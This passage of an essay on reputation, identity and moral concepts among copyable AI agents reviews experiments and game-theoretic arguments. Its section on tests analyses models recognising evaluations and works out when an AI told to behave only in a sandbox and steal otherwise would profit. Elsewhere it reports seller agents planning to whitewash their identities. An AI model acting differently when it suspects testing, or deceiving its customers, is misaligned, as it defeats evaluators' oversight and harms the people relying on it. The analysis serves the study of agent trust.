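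Some rules fall in between. Suppose two selfish copies can each choose a job that pays 7 or a job that pays 3, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. A rule that the lower-numbered copy takes the better job needs no enforcement, because the higher-numbered copy would get nothing by breaking it. But the higher-numbered copy has reason to want a different rule, such as taking turns, which would give each copy 5 on average. If it could easily find another partner who took turns, the lower-numbered copy would have to offer the same or lose it, as Baumard and colleagues' theory predicts for people. Copies with a shared goal would have no such dispute, because either rule gives a total of 10.

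The evidence so far from games and software projects shows that copies with compatible goals need conventions for who does what, who goes first, and how to check that the parts fit together. It doesn't show that they need norms, because the projects gave the agents little reason to cheat each other. An operator could change that by rewarding them differently. If each compiler agent had wanted to finish as many jobs as possible itself, it could have gained by locking all the easy jobs and leaving the hard ones to the others. The other agents would then have had a reason to watch for hoarded locks, remove them, and refuse to work with any agent that kept creating them.

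## How reputation works in tests and in real agent networks

Refusing to work with an agent that hoards locks deters it only if the others will recognise it next time. Some people think reputation fails when new names are easy to get, some would charge newcomers dues, and others would hold agents' owners responsible. They disagree partly about facts that can be checked, such as what it takes to get a new identity in practice and whether agents behave better when others keep records of what they do. Experiments have mostly tested the effect of records, using agents that cannot change their names, while evidence on what it takes to get a new identity comes mainly from real networks.

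### Language-model agents with fixed names

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a reputation system called RepuNet and tested it on 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. Some agents had instructions to care about the group and others to look after themselves. After each meeting, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1 and decides whether to stay in contact. The agent can also gossip about the partner, and it keeps a note on how others probably see it.

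The agents faced three situations. In one, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma. In another, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for each but good for everyone. In the last, an investor entrusted money to a partner, the money doubled, and the partner chose whether to divide it as promised. The table gives the cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

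| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Records clearly made a large difference, but gossip added only two to four percentage points. Agents relied mainly on their own judgements of partners they had already met, which is easier in a group of 20 than in a large market. About 90% of the gossip was positive, so agents seldom got warnings from it. The researchers did not test the system without the agents' notes about themselves, so some of the cooperation may have come from repeatedly asking agents about their own reputations rather than from the risk of losing partners.

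Each record carries an agent's name and ID number, and the same 20 agents play from start to finish. None can return under a new identity or add a copy of itself. The experiment shows that records can sustain cooperation under these conditions, which don't hold when agents can copy themselves.

Other tests with language models are less encouraging. *CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation did significantly less for cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. Giving agents deeper information about a partner's history made the results slightly worse, and 58% of the agents' explanations in the reputation games mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found that language models often judge reputation too leniently to prevent exploitation in the long run, which fits the positive gossip in RepuNet. Cheats may therefore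 be able to keep exploiting such agents without taking a new identity.

### How much agents need to see

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (AAAI 2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied much simpler agents that learn by trial and error and start with no idea of fairness. In each round, each of the 30 agents chose a partner, who could not refuse, and the two played a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. For each of the other agents, an agent remembered only the latest move it knew about.

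When agents knew only how others had treated them, both players cooperated in fewer than 20% of games, or a little over 40% if the chosen partner also learned from being chosen. The researchers then let one randomly selected agent watch each game. After about 17,000 training episodes, both players cooperated in more than 90% of games, and most agents had learned tit-for-tat. In a population of 50, the figure fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer raised it above 90% again.

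Observers also led agents to choose a wider range of partners, with the average rising from 1.5 different partners per episode to 4.26. Relying on so few partners had left an agent exposed if a familiar one began to defect.

These figures can be compared with Nowak's condition that q, the share of records an agent knows, must exceed c/b. Cooperating in this game lowers a player's own payoff by 1 (c) and raises the partner's by 3 (b), so q would have to exceed one third. In a version without observers, agents could see everyone's latest moves 30% of the time, and cooperation settled at around 85%. That 30% is just below the threshold, although Nowak's formula leaves out partner choice and personal experience.

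The population was fixed here too, and each agent's memory recorded every other agent as having either cooperated or defected, with no entry for a stranger. The agents therefore could not have learned to withhold cooperation from newcomers until they had earned it. A test of whitewashing would have to let agents recognise newcomers.

### Sellers with replaceable names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market in which a cheat's names can change. The market has 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all language-model agents, and runs for 50 rounds. A single cheat controls three, six or nine of the sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer and a car in mint condition sells for at least $42,500, so a deceived buyer can lose $37,500 or more. When buyers' approval of one of the cheat's names falls below 30%, the simulation replaces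 that name with a new one that starts at 80%.

Buyers coped with cheats better than the pessimistic view suggests. A cheat with three names took less than 5% of the market's revenue, and one with nine of the market's twelve names took between 10% and 17%. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while ratings for the cheat's names fell to between 40% and 50%. Telling buyers to be sceptical reduced the share of a cheat with six names by roughly another 30%.

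However, trade fell from about ten bids a round when the cheat had three names to about six when it had nine. Some of this drop was probably due to a shortage of honest sellers rather than distrust. A buyer sees up to five randomly chosen listings. If every seller has one listing, an average of 3.75 of the five come from honest sellers when the cheat has three names, and 1.25 when it has nine.

This was a hard test in one respect, because a new name with a rating of 80% faces almost no penalty for being new. But the simulation replaced bad names automatically, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would choose to whitewash.

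Lei and colleagues set up a ten-round market of GPT-4o agents, with ten sellers and ten buyers, and asked the sellers about their intentions before they acted. In 63% of cases, the answers showed that the seller intended to re-enter under a new identity, and every seller planned to take advantage of the end of the game.

Most sales were honest even when only ratings restrained the sellers. Sellers passed off poor products as good in about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%, although a poor product sold as good earned $6 and a good one sold honestly earned $4. Buyers had so much money that every product sold whatever the seller's rating, so a bad rating lost the seller nothing. Reputation therefore can't explain the sellers' honesty, which probably came from habits the model acquired in training.

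Neither experiment ran the same market with permanent names for comparison, and no other published experiment with language-model agents seems to have done so. It is still unknown how much of the cooperation in a system like RepuNet would remain if agents could change their names.

### Ratings on a public registry

New names can be easy to get in real agent networks. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the standard's use on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. The study flagged reviewers as probably belonging to a coordinated group if the first money in their accounts came from a common source.

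| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registrations offered a service that a customer could look up. On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts owned 58.5% of the agents. Some platforms register agents for their users, so this concentration is not always a sign of a Sybil attack. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

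At least 98.7% of the feedback records on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a completed task behind them. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents there normally use. One reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Shared funding does not prove shared control, since unrelated people can receive their first coins from the same exchange. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this activity may have been automated testing or an attempt to fill an empty registry, but ratings made for those reasons are no use to customers either.

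The median feedback record cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum, and reviewers needed no deposit or registration. One extra top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of that rating. Owners can also transfer an identity and its record to someone else, because the identity is held as a token.

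These figures support Hu and colleagues' view that open ratings are easy to fabricate. They don't show that better records would fail, because the registry used none of the defences described earlier, such as dues or trust measured from a known starting point. The study also didn't examine whether customers acted on the scores or agents changed their behaviour to protect them. For older markets, Karten and colleagues cite a finding that fake reviews on Amazon mislead buyers and weaken trust in ratings generally.

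### The owners behind Moltbook's agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents can post, comment, vote and earn "karma". It attracted wide attention in early 2026, when it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database exposed, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* counted only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A person could register any number of agents, and the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI system.

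The ratio is based on registered agents, and far fewer were active. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of coordination, such as identical posts under different names, in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. That count includes agents that only replied to their own posts, which is weak evidence of a shared controller. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) put 31% of 22,020 agents in groups of three or more with nearly the same name. This is probably an overestimate too, because one of the largest groups was 125 agents with some version of the name "Gpt", which unrelated people could easily choose.

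The number of owners is also uncertain. *The Moltbook Illusion* identified 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X, 30.9% of which had no followers. Some of these may have been throwaway accounts, so fewer people may have owned the agents than the count suggests.

Moltbook shows how many more names than controllers there can be when names are free, but it is a poor test of reputation. Karma did not decide who got paid work, and outsiders could alter posts and take over any agent's account until the company fixed a security flaw.

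### What the remedies stop and whom they exclude

Designers of agent markets have proposed several ways to make records harder to escape or fake. Besides whitewashing and Sybil attacks, they have to deal with silent replacement, in which an operator changes the software behind a trusted name without telling anyone.

| Remedy | Whitewashing | Sybil attack | Silent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Stops it if the deposit exceeds the gain from cheating | Helps if every name has to pay one | Helps if a customer can prove that the service got worse |
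| Personhood credential | Stops it if each person gets only one | Stops it on the same condition | No effect |
| Verified operator | Stops it if the record follows the operator | Stops it unless the attacker uses other people's agents | Gives the customer someone to hold responsible |
| Proof of unchanged software | Little effect | No effect | Stops it for whatever the proof covers |

Deposits have the best experimental support. In the version of Lei and colleagues' market with deposits, a seller who claimed high quality had to deposit $8, and a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars and honesty earns 4, so lying earns less once p exceeds one quarter. Deposits reduced false sales from 46 per run to 14 and left both sellers and buyers better off. They helped less when sellers received messages that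 a price war was under way, reducing false sales only from about 10 per run to 8.

But deposits tend to exclude sellers with little capital. A seller with $18 could make four good products at $4 each, or only one if it also had to put down an $8 deposit for each. Deposits also suit tiny transactions badly. Ramji and colleagues note that services which hold a payment until an evaluator approves the work can have a minimum of $1, a hundred times the typical payment between agents. *Tempting the Agent* adds that a larger stake can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work. And a seller's deposit doesn't deter false reviews unless the reviewers risk money too.

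A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. It could serve the same purpose as the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed. If Moltbook had given each person one vote, its 1.5 million agents would have had about 17,000 votes between them. Ramji and colleagues object that such credentials don't indicate the quality of a service and that standards designed for humans fit software agents poorly. Somebody also has to enrol people and check that nobody enrols twice. The scheme excludes anyone who can't or won't enrol and any agent with no human behind it, and it fails if people rent out their credentials.

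Ordinary online platforms already tie accounts to verified operators. As *Tempting the Agent* describes, they may ask for a verified means of payment or business documents, and when something goes wrong they can exclude the operator or rely on a contract. One check can cover all of an operator's agents, which favours large operators. Someone with a single agent that has earned $0.70 would lose money on even a $1 check. Verification also excludes people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

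Verification does not help if an attacker takes over agents that belong to honest people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts this as a Sybil attack and cites an experiment in which a minority of compromised agents drew the rest of a debating group towards a conclusion the attacker had chosen. If Moltbook had kept a record for each owner, anyone who used the exposed accounts could have damaged the records of innocent owners.

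Proofs of unchanged software are the least developed of these remedies. One method uses a secure part of a computer's hardware to sign a statement identifying the program that is running. Another uses cryptography to show that a particular model produced a particular answer. ERC-8004 includes a registry for the results of such checks, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working version of this registry on the three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

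Even a perfect proof of which program an agent runs would not stop a Sybil attack, since a thousand copies could all prove that they run the same approved program. The proof could help customers follow a bad record from one name to another, but only until the operator made a small change to the software. Requiring proof could also shut out many small businesses, because an operator who rents a model from another company would need that company's cooperation. The proof would have to cover the agent's instructions and memory as well as its model, as in Hu and colleagues' proposal.

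A customer who wants protection against a seller disappearing or an agent changing without notice needs to know both who is responsible for the agent and what software it runs. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) concludes that existing work has not fully solved how to link user, code and responsibility in a way others can verify.

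## Whether the remaining pressures would produce moral concepts

Good records, deposits and known owners can make cheating unprofitable, but an agent that behaves well only for that reason is different from a person who thinks cheating is wrong. Baumard and colleagues want partner choice to explain the person's motive as well as the behaviour. Their explanation of the motive may not hold for agents that can copy themselves or change their names.

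### Why being fair can be the cheapest way to seem fair

Suppose you can choose between two partners, Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when doing so serves his own, while Ann respects them because she thinks they matter in themselves. If a safe chance to cheat comes up, Bob is more likely to take it, so anyone who can tell the two apart will choose Ann.

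Bob will find it hard to hide his motives, because people watch how others decide as well as what they decide. Baumard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital $1 million. They thought best of an administrator who quickly chose the boy. People were outraged by one who hesitated, even if he saved the boy in the end. But when the choice was which of two boys to save, they preferred an administrator who took a long time, so Bob would have to fake the right amount of hesitation every time.

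Someone who behaves morally only to look good has to keep working out whether anyone is watching, and a single mistake can ruin his reputation with everyone who hears about it. Baumard and colleagues conclude that the most efficient way to get a good moral reputation may be to deserve it. They think concern for fairness developed in two steps. People first shared fairly for selfish reasons, because partners left those who didn't. Competition to be chosen then favoured people who cared about fairness for its own sake. This second step could start with one person, who would be chosen more often even if nobody else had the same motive.

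Partner choice theory explains only part of morality. Someone who would sacrifice his own interests and yours for the good of a larger group may be admirable, but you would not want him as a business partner. Partner choice favours fairness towards potentially useful partners, but gives no obvious reason to be fair to anyone else.

### The calculation with replaceable names

Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance of discovery and L the value of the partners a known cheat loses. Cheating pays if

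g > pL.

Suppose an agent gains g = 5 by cheating and has a probability p = 0.2 of being caught and losing L = 100. Its expected loss is 20, so honesty is the better choice. But if a new identity costs only 10, an agent that is caught will buy one instead of losing 100. The expected loss falls to 2, which is less than the gain, so cheating becomes the better choice. To deter cheating, a new identity has to cost at least 25, including any dues, because 0.2 × 25 equals the gain of 5.

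But Bob can make the same calculation and cheat only when he thinks it is safe. Ann's policy of never cheating is better than his only if he is wrong often enough to lose overall. If he can't replace his name, he gains 5 each time he cheats but loses 100 each time he is wrong, so he would do better never to cheat if he is wrong more than 5% of the time.

| Cost of a new identity | Cheating with a 20% chance of discovery | How often Bob must be wrong about "safe" occasions for Ann's policy to be better |
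|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gains 3 on average | More than 50% |
| 25 | Breaks even | More than 20% |
| 100 or more | Loses 15 on average | More than 5% |

When a name costs 25, ordinary cheating is no longer profitable, but a careful calculator still does better than Ann. As names get cheaper, the pressure towards real fairness therefore weakens before ordinary cheating becomes profitable.

Bob's other problems are also different for an AI agent. It can work out the risks more easily than a person can, and it has no facial expressions to give it away. But many agents write out their reasoning, and anyone who can read it may see motives that Bob could keep to himself.

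### Dispositions that others can inspect

Copying can also make an agent easier to know. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that a customer may be able to predict a software agent by reading its code or running a copy in a simulated environment.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts the AI and it behaves, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. But Bobble could instruct it to steal everything, which would bring in $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither gains anything.

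Bobble then lets Alice pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it would do. In one equilibrium, Alice tests the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing, while Bobble tells it to steal only 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If a test cost only $100, the chance of theft would fall to 0.1%. In another equilibrium, Bobble usually steals and Alice leaves without testing, so cheap tests make trust possible but don't guarantee it. In other games, simulation leaves both players worse off, for instance when they can cooperate only if one of them keeps something private.

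Partial information about the other program can also help cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that each receive some information about the other before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and the more of it emerged when successful strategies spread. But programs can still be deceptive when their code is readable. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and some of the strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive.

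In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) uses visible dispositions to argue that it is rational to be moral. He contrasts "straightforward maximizers", who always do what is best for themselves, with "constrained maximizers", who keep fair agreements with others who will keep them too. Constrained maximizers can expect to do better if there are enough of them and they can usually tell the two types apart.

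An example with Hofstadter's payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects) shows how well they have to tell. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers, m the chance that two of them recognise each other, and f the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for its own kind. If they defect whenever they don't recognise a partner, they do better than straightforward maximizers when

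m/f > 3/2 + 1/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, the constrained agents must recognise each other at least 2.5 times as often as they are fooled. If their recognition rate, m, is 0.8, the rate at which they are fooled, f, must be below 0.32. If only one in ten agents is constrained, f must be below about 0.12 for the same m. Repeated tests on copies could make such accuracy much easier to reach.

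Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier shows only that constraint is advantageous under these two conditions. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, thinks the argument may hold only for one actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. That could describe a developer releasing a new agent into a market where the other agents' dispositions are already fixed, but not a market where all the developers keep adjusting to each other.

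Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier shows at most that being trustworthy is in our interests while we are negotiating. Once the other side has done its part, we might do better to lose that disposition just long enough to break our promise. Copying strengthens this objection. People can seldom change their character so briefly, but an operator can show a customer a trustworthy copy, take the payment and then run a different version.

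Visible dispositions can also help extortionists. Parfit imagines being on a desert island with someone who has a bomb and visibly carries out threats. The best defence may be to become someone who visibly ignores threats. But if the other person has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut, both will die. Visibility makes many kinds of commitment useful, including bad ones, but partner choice can favour the fair ones because people can avoid a known extortionist, which the islander cannot do.

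### Agents that recognise tests or change after them

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell when it is in a sandbox or can't act on that knowledge. Current models can often tell. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main developers did better than its predecessors.

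Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a finding that models that say they are in a test behave much the same as they otherwise would. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

If an agent does act on recognising a test, even a modest ability to recognise tests can defeat Alice. Suppose Bobble tells its AI to behave whenever it recognises a sandbox and to steal otherwise. Honesty earns Bobble $25,000, while the trick earns $150,000 each time the AI passes Alice's testing. The trick is therefore more profitable if the AI recognises more than one sandbox in six, even if Alice always tests. If it recognises half of them, three independent tests are enough to deter Bobble, because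 the AI will pass all three only one time in eight. But if the same clue reveals every test, adding more tests doesn't help. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests stay informative only if their designers allow for this kind of reasoning.

A fork may also behave differently after a sound test. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share rose above three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the share increased. Its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it was not concealing bad intentions. A customer who tested this model with reasoning on could still get harmful behaviour from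 it if the operator later turned reasoning off to save money.

### Promises and blame after a fork

Promises, blame and desert normally attach to someone who remains one person. Suppose an agent takes Ada's payment and promises to translate a book, then forks into B and C before starting. Both remember making the promise, and it is not obvious which of them owes her the translation.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a human version of this case. Surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both resulting people remember the original person's life. They are two people, so they can't both be the original, and there is no good reason to pick one over the other. Parfit concluded that the original person is neither of them, but that what matters in survival continues in both.

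If a promise binds only the exact agent that made it, then B and C owe Ada nothing, and any agent can escape its debts by forking. If each owes her a full translation, she gets two after paying for one. If each owes half, she may end up with half a book. A better solution is joint and several liability, which often applies to business partners. Ada can demand the whole translation from either fork, but only once, and B and C settle between themselves who does the work. She is then about as well off as she would have been without the fork. If B and C share a goal, they won't mind which of them does it. If each wants to keep its time for itself, they will need a rule, such as requiring whoever kept the money to do the work.

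Blame depends more on timing. If the agent cheated Ada before it forked, both successors, B and C, remember doing it and have whatever traits led to it. If B cheats her after the fork, C is not to blame unless the agent had planned the fraud before it forked.

B's conduct is evidence about C even when C has cheated nobody. Suppose that one lineage in ten is dishonest, that copies from dishonest lineages cheat in half of their deals, and that copies from honest ones cheat in 1%. After B cheats once, the chance that C comes from a dishonest lineage rises from 10% to about 85%, unless the two have diverged, so a careful customer will avoid C.

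Among people, a bad record is usually a reason to avoid the same person who deserves the blame. Among forks, it is a reason to avoid the whole lineage, even though only one member may be to blame. Partner choice alone favours avoiding every fork in the lineage, because that is safer for each customer. Customers as a group may have a reason to treat innocent forks more fairly, because a fork that everyone shuns whatever it does gains nothing by being honest. But each customer would prefer that someone else take the risk of trusting it.

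The hardest case is an operator that deletes an offender and restarts it from a state saved before the offence. The restored copy doesn't remember the offence and never intended it, and the mind that intended the harm no longer exists. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes how much human judgements of blame, punishment and character depend on what the offender had in mind, and how legal standards of liability reflect this. It is hard to see how the restored copy could deserve punishment for something it has not done. Compensation is easier to assign, because the owner or the lineage can pay it whatever the copy intended. A customer also has good reason to be wary of the copy, since it has the same dispositions that led to the offence.

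### Selection, learning and training

Partner choice could produce moral concepts through reproduction, as in the account of human evolution by Baumard and colleagues. Something similar could happen to AI agents if operators copied the ones that customers chose, but customers would have to detect small differences in motive. Otherwise they would choose agents that were skilled at calculating when to act fairly as often as agents that really were fair.

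An agent can also learn from its own dealings. Most of the trial-and-error learners that Leung and colleagues studied came to play tit-for-tat, which gets them only as far as the first of the two steps. They could see each other's moves but not motives, so nothing in the experiment rewarded an agent for caring about fairness. An agent may also lose what it learns this way when its operator clears its memory.

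Developers could instil moral concepts without any partner choice among agents. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of promises, excuses and accusations, and developers then train them to behave in approved ways. The honest sellers in Lei and colleagues' market probably got their habits this way. When an agent like this calls an offer unfair, it may be using a concept that humans developed. A fair test of the partner-choice theory would need agents that had never learned from human language. Researchers could let these agents choose partners, vary how easily they could change names or inspect each other, and see whether they began to refuse profitable chances to cheat.

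Partner choice may still matter, because customers choose between developers. A company whose agents cheat may lose business, and it can retrain the model behind all of them at once. This pressure works even if agents change names, as long as the company keeps its own. But it rewards developers for agents that customers believe are fair, so it favours real fairness only if the appearance is hard to fake.

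### Following a norm and grasping one

Sceptics argue that an agent can do everything a norm requires without any idea that it has an obligation. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it, and two copies will cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough. It behaves much as Gauthier's constrained maximizers do. But DupocBot is only a few lines long, and hardly anyone would think it understands what a promise is. On the sceptical view, better records and inspections would produce more agents like DupocBot, and a language model that also talked about duty would only be repeating what people write.

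The functional reply is that having a concept means being able to use it. Someone who understands promises can tell a broken promise from one that was impossible to keep. They know that a promise still binds them when it becomes inconvenient and that the other person can release them from it. They try to make up for breaking one, and they object when a stranger breaks a promise to somebody else. DupocBot can do none of this. If an agent could do all of it in unfamiliar situations, and acted accordingly, it is not clear what understanding it would lack. Whether it feels guilt seems to be a separate question, since a person who felt no guilt could still know what they owed.

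The functional reply is the stronger one, but it sets a high standard that fluent talk about duty does not meet. Conduct is better evidence. An agent that is only calculating should start to cheat when the chance of discovery falls far enough, while one that regards a promise as binding should still keep it unless the other party releases it. Most people respect others' interests in anonymous experiments even when they gain nothing by it, according to Baumard and colleagues. The same experiment is harder to run on an AI agent, because one that suspects a test will never believe that the chance of discovery is zero, so a calculating agent might pass. Measurements of a model's internal state may help, since Kaplan found that they revealed changes that the model's answers did not. But they track particular traits, such as a tendency to give harmful answers, rather than a grasp of obligation.

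Partner choice could still reward agents for using moral concepts, because tests and contracts can't cover everything that may go wrong. If a translation arrives late, a partner like DupocBot can only cooperate or defect, while a partner that can accept a good excuse, reject a bad one and agree on fair compensation can keep working with the customer. Customers who want long and varied dealings would have reason to choose the second kind of partner, wherever it got its concepts. Customers making one small payment to an agent they will never meet again would do just as well with DupocBot.
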